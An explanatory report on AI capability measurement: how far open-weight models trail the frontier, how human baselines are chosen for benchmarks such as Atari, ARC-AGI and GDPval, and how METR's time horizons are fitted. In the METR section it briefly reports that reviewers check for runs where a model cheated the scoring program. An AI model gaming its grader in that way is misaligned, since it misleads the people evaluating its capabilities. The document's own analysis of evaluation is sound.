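The choice of tests can matter more than any of this. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, the model looked about as capable as leading models released 2 months earlier. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and included tests that aren't public.

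Its results show an uneven gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, then the strongest model in the comparison. The last column gives GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by DeepSeek's.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 | 5.2 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 44% | 34 | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% | 33 | 4.4 |
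| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 7 | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.7 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 | 1.0 |

The gap between the models is larger on SWE-Bench than on GPQA in points, but smaller in odds. On the mathematics test, there is no gap in any unit and the lag is zero months. Both models have nearly solved that test, so measuring in months doesn't help distinguish them.

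CAISI's overall scores were 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek, on a scale where 200 points mean roughly three times the odds of solving a given task. The 460-point gap therefore means that GPT-5.5 has about 13 times the odds. This is more than any ratio in the table, probably in large part because it refers to single tasks, while mixing very easy and very hard tasks in a benchmark reduces the measured difference between two models.

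*How far behind are open models?* similarly found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI warns that its own four-month figure may be too low because developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. The figure may also be too low because the leading companies don't release all their best models.

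Later estimates vary by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December overall and Claude Opus 4.6 from February in hacking and other cyber tasks, a lag of about six months overall and four in cyber. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts recent open models 4–7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a cyber lag of 6–7 months in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. It also lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

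Estimates of the gap disagree most for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that only the newest American models beat it on Artificial Analysis's tests, and describes the gap as a couple of weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the release, placed it significantly below the leaders in cyber. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to write code exploiting 41 known browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 therefore scores about 60% as high as the leaders when measured by steps completed, but zero when measured by full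 takeovers. The general and cyber results may both be right, since they measure different skills.

In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a possible lag of up to nine months, which is compatible with the 3% figure China Daily reported seven weeks earlier.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

If capability grows exponentially and the trailing model stays a fixed time behind the leader, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant while the difference grows. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the time horizon of leading models on hacking tasks doubles every 5.7 months, and that the open-weight model GLM-5 is 5.7 months behind. A model that stays that far behind on the same trend always has half the leader's horizon. When the leader's horizon is 3.2 hours, the follower's is 1.6 hours.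 After four doublings, which take just under two years, their horizons are 51 and 26 hours, and the difference has grown from 1.6 hours to about 26.

If the leading models improve faster while the lag stays at 5.7 months, the ratio between leading and trailing models grows. Shortening the doubling time from 5.7 to 3.6 months raises that ratio from twofold to threefold.

A lag also doesn't measure how far the leading models have advanced since they passed the trailing model's level. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cyber because it matched a February model. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. On CAISI's test of writing exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. GLM-5.2's lag would have been the same if Mythos Preview had scored only 45%. AISI therefore cautions that the narrower lag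 doesn't predict whether open models will match the April jumps.

### Fixed thresholds and contests

The lag in months is the right measure for a danger that appears at a fixed level of capability, such as guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon. AISI treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. The lag should be measured with a test of that particular ability, because a general index can overstate or understate it by months. Fogelson and colleagues add that improvements beyond such a threshold may matter little, so a lead only gives defenders more time. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models completed it in six or seven, but a one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry.

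Contests are different because only relative strength counts. Chess engines on cheap phones can all beat the world champion, so their results against people no longer separate them, but the stronger engine still beats the weaker one. Head-to-head results are the best measure for rivals who face each other directly. Fogelson and colleagues exclude purely positional rewards from their theorems. If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, for example, a tiny lead wins all of it, even on a measure where the scores converge.

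They apply the same distinction to export controls on AI chips. Restricting a rival's compute delays the rival if the capability that matters is bounded, but can keep the rival behind for as long as the restriction lasts if that capability is unbounded. A buyer with a fixed set of tasks can just compare success rates on those tasks.

None of these measures shows whether the leader could slow down without losing its lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. China's progress comes partly from its own chips, data and researchers, and partly from American technology, including distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The more China's progress depends on American technology, the more a slowdown in the United States would slow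 China too, but the current gap doesn't show how large that dependence is.

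## Choosing a human baseline

Comparing models with one another shows which is better, but not whether any of them is good. A forecaster's hit rate doesn't show this either, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that predicting every sunrise correctly would impress nobody, so forecasting scores need to be compared with those of groups whose ability we roughly understand, such as the general public or CIA analysts. The same is true of most AI metrics. Human baselines are the easiest to interpret, because few people know what 150 points on a capability index means, but most have some idea of what it means to do a job as well as an experienced professional. But people differ enormously, so "human level" can be almost anywhere on a scale, depending on who took the test and under what conditions.

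The human-normalized score sets random play or guessing at 0 and a chosen human result at 1 (or 100%):

(AI − random)/(human − random).

This formula, which *EVaDE* (2025) applies to video games, puts games with different scoring systems on one scale. The normalized score becomes unstable when people barely beat chance. If a model scores 50% on a test where guessing earns 25%, its normalized score is 38% when people score 90%, but 500% when they score 30%. A slightly better group of people who scored 35% would halve that to 250%.

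Like the correction for guessing, this formula can't change the shape of the trend on a single test, but it can distort an average over several tests because it multiplies each test's raw gains by 1/(human − random). If random guessing scores 25%, one more right answer per hundred questions adds about 1.5 percentage points to the normalized score when people score 90%, and 20 when they score 30%. The tests that people find hardest can therefore dominate the average.

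### Atari: one tester against the world records

For years, researchers who tested AI on Atari video games mostly used the scores of a single professional games tester as the human baseline. These scores were published with an early agent called DQN. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced them with world records, which had a median of 4,400% on the tester's scale. Rainbow, then a leading agent, had a median score of about 200% against the tester but 4.2% against the records, and it was superhuman by the new standard in only 2 of 58 games.

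Playing time also mattered, because the record holders had played for hours, whereas researchers usually stopped the agents after 5 or 30 minutes. In easy games where an agent never dies, its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and found that it beat no records with a 5-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit and three with no limit. Its median normalized score only moved from 2.35% to 2.83%. The time limit therefore changed the number of superhuman games, but it affected the median much less than the choice of people did.

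Researchers later claimed superhuman performance for an agent that beat the usual baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejects such claims and argues that human world records represent human ability better. But those records overstate typical human ability, since most people will never come near them. The tester's scores are suitable for judging whether an agent has learned to play competently, and the records for judging how much room for improvement is left.

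Whether an agent counted as "superhuman" also depended on how researchers averaged its scores across games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games in which agents' normalized scores are high enough to inflate the mean. On a set of 26 games, an agent that goes from 1,000% to 3,600% in one game raises its mean by 100 percentage points without improving at anything else. The median avoids this, but it depends only on the size of the middle results. An agent could fail completely at almost half the games and keep the same median. The interquartile mean is a compromise that drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest.

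*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports all three for the same agents:

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 949% | 177% | 189% |
| PPO | 447% | 173% | 190% |
| R2D2 | 631% | 132% | 155% |
| IMPALA | 1,655% | 233% | 317% |
| IMPALA-Macro | 1,801% | 236% | 269% |

DQN's mean score is twice PPO's, but the two are level in the other two columns. R2D2 has a higher mean than PPO but scores lower in both other columns. IMPALA-Macro is ahead of IMPALA only when the extreme results are included.

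Medians are also noisy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) trained several algorithms 100 times each on 26 games. For one algorithm, the medians from five runs and from all 100 differed by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over a rival. They estimated that reliable medians need 50–100 runs, which most research groups can't afford. A series of small improvements in the median, each based on a handful of runs, could therefore be partly luck.

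### Who took the test

A human baseline is an experiment on people, so readers need to know how researchers ran it, but they can rarely find out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports included in a popular toolkit for testing models on images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) applied a checklist to 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

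Two accurate summaries of the same people's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles can differ widely. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes a study of the first version in which online workers solved an average of 64% of the public evaluation tasks. Ten workers attempted each task, and for 99% of the tasks, at least one of the ten succeeded.

The official ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard lists a human panel at 100%. On average, nine or ten people tried each task, and at least two of them solved it at least partially. The post estimates that the average tester solved 53% or less of the tasks used to score AI. Pooling can easily produce such a difference. If ten people each have an independent 50% chance of solving a task, at least two of them will solve it 99% of the time. The panel was also certain to score 100%, because the designers kept only the tasks that met the two-person rule.

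Pay can affect the result too. ARC-AGI-2's testers earned $5 for each task they solved, on top of a fee for attending, and could attempt as many tasks as they liked in 90 minutes. They could earn the most by skipping any that looked difficult. ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions, used a similar scheme. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a few testers who rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones. The designers excluded those sessions because the testers seemed to have misunderstood the incentive. Even in the remaining sessions, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although testers had about 20 minutes per game. Many people apparently gave up when they could have continued, so the failures don't show what a determined person could do.

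### How human play enters the ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3 has no separate human score to beat, because human play is part of the formula. If people need h actions to complete a level and a model needs a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count more toward the game's score, which is capped at 100%.

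ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that h used to be the second-best player's number of actions and is now the median player's. Suppose the second-best player needed 14 actions and the median player needed 20. A model that needs 20 would have scored 49% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. Together, this change and a higher cap on level scores added only about half a percentage point. The likely reason, at least for AI, is that models were failing most levels at the time, and a failed level scores zero under either baseline.

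The median covers only the players who completed the level. The 25 public games are easier than the ones used for official scores, yet people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%), and in 15 of the games fewer than half of the players reached the end. If ARC Prize also counted failures, the median player on the hardest levels would not have finished, so any model that did would beat them. At least two people finished each environment, which is the sense in which "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" is true, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

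ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the median player's efficiency on every level. The formula is slightly more lenient, because extra credit on one level can make up for a weak result on another. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels in a run that scored 98.6%.

### Two setups for the same model

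ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes a score of 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup. The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted setup, used for the 100% score, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories so they still fit.

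In July, OpenAI found that under the official setup an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again at every move and lost access to its oldest moves as the history grew. Retaining the model's reasoning and summarizing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that people actually use its models this way. ARC Prize replies that a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a generally intelligent system should manage with it.

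Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different comparisons. The adapted setup seems closer for comparing models with people, since the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. For comparing models with each other, the standard setup has the advantage of being the same for every model. The two setups also rank the models differently. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, while ARC Prize's results page puts it behind, with 97.7% to Astra's 100%.

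Mixing the setups distorts the trend. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 percentage points. The results page lists that July score alongside GPT-6's September score of almost 100%, which comes from the adapted setup, so the gain looks like 92 points in eight weeks. From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, the standard score rose by another 7.6 points, while the adapted score could rise by only 0.1 because it had nearly reached its ceiling.

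### Individuals and teams in forecasting

AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Metaculus also compares bots with professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

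These results are compatible because a team is harder to beat than its members are individually. Suppose ten forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their forecasts multiplies the error variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/10. If ρ is 0.5, the team's error variance is 45% lower than an individual's. The best AI systems can therefore beat every person who enters a contest alone but only match a team of ten professionals.

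Wilson's comparison gives both sides the benefit of pooling. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced an update, a reader objected that it was unfair to compare a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record). A model that trails such a crowd may still be better than most of the people in it. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since made that objection less important.

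### Win rates and pass marks

For work such as reports or designs, judges can ask either whether the AI's version is better than a professional's or whether it is good enough to use.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach. The benchmark covers 44 occupations, with tasks based on the work of professionals who had an average of 14 years of experience. It found that the leading models were improving roughly linearly and approaching the experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison and reports the share of tasks on which a blinded judge rates the AI's work at least as good as the expert's.

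Counting ties as successes raises the score that represents equality above 50%. If judges call 20% of comparisons a tie, two equally good workers will each win 40% and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. A model with a win-or-tie rate of 50% is then still behind, since it wins 30% and loses 50%. Random errors by the judge also make progress look slower than it is. In *Joules-to-GDP*, an AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. If a judge gives the wrong verdict at random in 28% of cases, a model that truly wins 90% of comparisons will appear to win about 68%.

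A win rate also ignores margins. A model that is slightly better than the expert every time scores 100%, and the metric can't show further improvement. The trend also continues only while developers keep publishing win rates. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval figure for GPT-6 Astra.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, with the standard for employees as the pass mark. No model met that standard on any task, so all six would score zero if only passes counted. The graders also awarded partial credit, and on that measure Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. A lower pass mark would also change the results, since two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center.

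GDPval and Epoch's test can both be accurate, because a model can produce a better report than a professional in half of all cases and still make, in most of its reports, an error that an employer wouldn't accept. The tasks also differ. Those in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) require models to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do. The pass mark is the better guide for an employer who wants to hand over a job without checking the results, while partial credit or a win rate is more useful if someone will review and correct the work.

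### Crossing dates

The claim "AI passed human level in 2026" gives a date but no rate of progress. If people average 60% on a test, models that improve from 58% to 62% during 2026 and models that improve from 20% to 95% both pass the human average that year.

The date when models cross the human baseline also depends on the baseline chosen. If scores rise by r points a year, raising the baseline by d points delays the crossing by d/r years, so the choice matters most when progress is slow. Replacing an average person at 53% with an expert at 98% delays the crossing by nine years when models gain 5 points a year, but by only six months when they gain 90.

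By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had roughly matched the average tester on ARC-AGI-2. Eleven months later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, still below the human panel's 100%. Models may never reach 100%, because some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer. On ARC-AGI-3, leading models scored under 1% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had passed the average tester's estimated 48% on the standard setup, even though its games were harder than the ones used for that estimate. A reporter could correctly write either that AI had passed the average person or that it was still far short of the benchmark's human standard.

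Several human baselines on the same test are more informative than one, because the time between AI passing the average person and passing the best person shows how quickly it is moving through the human range. The gap between AI and a human baseline, measured at regular intervals, also shows this. In Wilson's comparison, the professionals' lead over the bots fell from 20 points in spring 2025 to close to zero a year later, which is much more informative than the date of the tie alone.

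Once a model passes the human baseline, the comparison remains useful only if the metric has room above human level. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median player, but because of ARC-AGI-3's cap, a model that needed only a tenth as many would score hardly any higher. The raw ratio of actions would still show the difference.

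## Measuring capability in human working time

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so the result is in minutes or hours, which are much easier to grasp than points on a capability index. But the horizon is estimated from a fitted curve, and reasonable analysts can use the same test runs and get estimates that differ by a factor of 1.5 or more.

### From stopwatch to horizon

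According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4) rather than the arithmetic mean of 2.5. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and Fithian notes that it used an expert's figure instead.

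METR then runs each model on every task, typically six to eight times. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs where the model cheated the scoring program.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR, gives the formula:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

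Here t is the task's length in human time, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. This is the formula behind the capability index, with the same S-shaped function σ, except that the logarithm of human time replaces an estimated difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

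p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

| Task length | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 98% | 91% | 82% | 66% | 50% | 40% |

The 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is 18 minutes and the 99% horizon is 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

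Doubling h adds β × ln 2 to the log-odds of success on every task. In this example, that is 0.42, which would raise success on 4-hour tasks from 66% to 75%. If slopes stay the same, a steady rise in log-odds therefore appears as a constant doubling time when capability is measured in hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. METR says that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over 2 hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found that all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the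 runs had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the success rate suggests.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so a 2-hour task is one that a freelancer or new hire could do in 2 hours. Someone who already knows the project would probably need less time.

### Changing the tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced its first task suite (1.0) with a larger one (1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used mostly the same models. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but in doublings per year the pace rose 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

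The trend steepened because the new suite lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones.

| Model | Horizon on suite 1.0 | Horizon on suite 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

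Between the first and last rows, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new doubling time lies inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance, because the interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two suites have most of their tasks in common.

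A few tasks can greatly change one model's estimated horizon. Barry recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7.2. The drop came mainly from removing RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 86–100% of runs on four of its five tasks, up from 0–50% for Opus 4.5. These high scores seem real, because Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of work generally.

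A model's measured time horizon also depends on the test conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the model's horizon was probably 15–40 minutes on another set of tasks when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same forecasters had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

### Changing the curve

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, which heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model fails, the natural logarithm of the probability drops by 6.9, compared with 2.3 if the curve predicted 90%. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, so the best fit is a shallow curve that avoids predicting near-certain success on them. A shallow curve also crosses 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over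 30 hours on which failures could lower the curve's far end.

Barry showed how strong this effect is by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. But the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and simple rolling averages. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours, the first could fall to 7.8 hours and the second could rise to 2.4 hours. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave all models the same slope. Estimating a separate slope for each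 model, as METR usually does, apparently adds more noise than information.

Each model's fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements. METR (2026) points out that better results on the hardest tasks can lower the 80% horizon by flattening the curve. A reported fall in reliability could therefore come from progress on long tasks.

METR also found a mistake in its own calculation, which until March 2026 included a penalty that made every slope too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less, so the mistake had slightly exaggerated the trend.

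Dropping the fixed success rate makes a bigger difference. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as METR's human testers, who also fail more often on longer tasks. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The difference comes mostly from the shapes of the success curves. If human success also follows a logistic curve, with slope γ compared with the AI's slope β, the logarithm of the task length where the curves cross grows β/(β − γ) times as fast as ln h. A human slope 72% of the AI's would produce the observed factor of 3.6 between the doubling times, while a slope 90% of the AI's would produce a factor of 10. Comparing AI with human reliability is sensible, but the resulting growth rate depends heavily on a human curve estimated from few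 attempts.

### Errors in the human times

People differ so much in speed that a task's length is a rough estimate. Barry found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates were within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in suite 1.1 that were at least eight hours long.

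Random errors in time labels probably make the longest labels too long on average, which inflates the horizons of the models that can do the tasks with those labels. Suppose many tasks really take 4 hours and few take 16. A task labeled 16 hours is then more likely to be a 4-hour task with a large error than a 16-hour task with none.

Barry estimated the size of this bias by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this correction reduced the 50% horizon by about 25–40% with METR's usual curve, though Barry couldn't rule out anything between no reduction and 60%. A cruder correction, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

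ErnestScribbler's reanalysis fits with most of this. It changed doubling times by less than 10%, but horizons by up to a factor of 2.3. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. But Barry's correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so it affects the slope as well as the level. If only the newest horizon in a two-year trend has to come down by 30%, which is about half a doubling, a doubling time of 131 days should be about 144. That error is modest over two years but would be serious over the latest six months, when half a doubling is a much larger share of the total progress.

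### Equal multiples and equal progress

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption, let difficulty follow any rising curve shared by all the AI systems, and found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

The new curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2–15 minutes. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

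Fithian's statistical model also gives each system an ability score in log-odds units, which don't refer to human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996), and more closely than Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks with slightly wrong labels on the vertical axis. Readers can rely on the line to see whether ability has risen steadily, but they need the correction to interpret "4 minutes" or "15 minutes" literally.

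None of this guarantees that human working time will still indicate how hard a task is for AI above 30 hours, where the suite has no tasks. A week-long project might be much harder for AI than a day-long one, or barely harder if it mostly repeats short steps. METR tries to avoid such repetitive tasks, and counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Other kinds of work

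METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the time-horizon measure to nine other benchmarks, in areas such as scientific questions, computer use and self-driving. METR warns that each result is fairly noisy but finds a similar trend in aggregate. Horizon lengths differ across domains far more than their growth rates do, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

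A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that the errors in the nine benchmarks aren't independent. The critic says that many of the task lengths are guesses rather than measurements, that the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that developers train intensively for all of them. These are good reasons to treat the agreement among the nine trends as weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations, but they don't explain why the horizons should grow exponentially.

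A time horizon is also meaningful only if the time a task takes humans predicts whether AI will succeed at it, and sometimes it barely does. Fithian reports that METR found a low correlation between the two on questions about videos, and that *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026) found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

When human time hardly affects whether a model succeeds, β is close to zero and the curve is almost flat. If β is 0.6, raising a model's success rate from 50% to 55% on tasks at its 50% horizon multiplies that horizon by 1.4. If β is 0.1, the same improvement multiplies it by 7.4, and the 80% horizon is about a million times shorter than the 50% horizon. Plain success rates would describe progress on such tasks better, even though an analyst could draw an impressive exponential from the horizons.

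### METR's November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR's suite had become too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. In May, METR added a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests with new, harder tasks. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On most of the coding and optimization tasks, models match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

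Connecting the new figure to the old ones would be a mistake, because the trend depends on which February estimate is used. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every 7.7 months, which looks like a sharp slowdown. But Barry's estimate for Opus 4.6, after removing public tasks and correcting for noise, was 5.3 hours, which is within the margin of error of the 12-hour figure. Starting from 5.3 hours gives 2.3 doublings, or one every 3.8 months, and the apparent slowdown disappears.

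Cotra's forecasts illustrate the same difficulty. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, Cotra thought that guess was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January guess, but it comes from different tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the January guess or the March view was right.

METR also tested work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 now rate "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year ago. These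 ratings are ordinal, so they can show improvement but not a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

### Horizons in the workplace

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the largest published gap between benchmark and workplace horizons. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google about work inside the two companies to argue that horizons there are far shorter than influential forecasts imply. At 80% success, the horizons Naam derives for matching models are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when the comparison uses the best models available on September 1.

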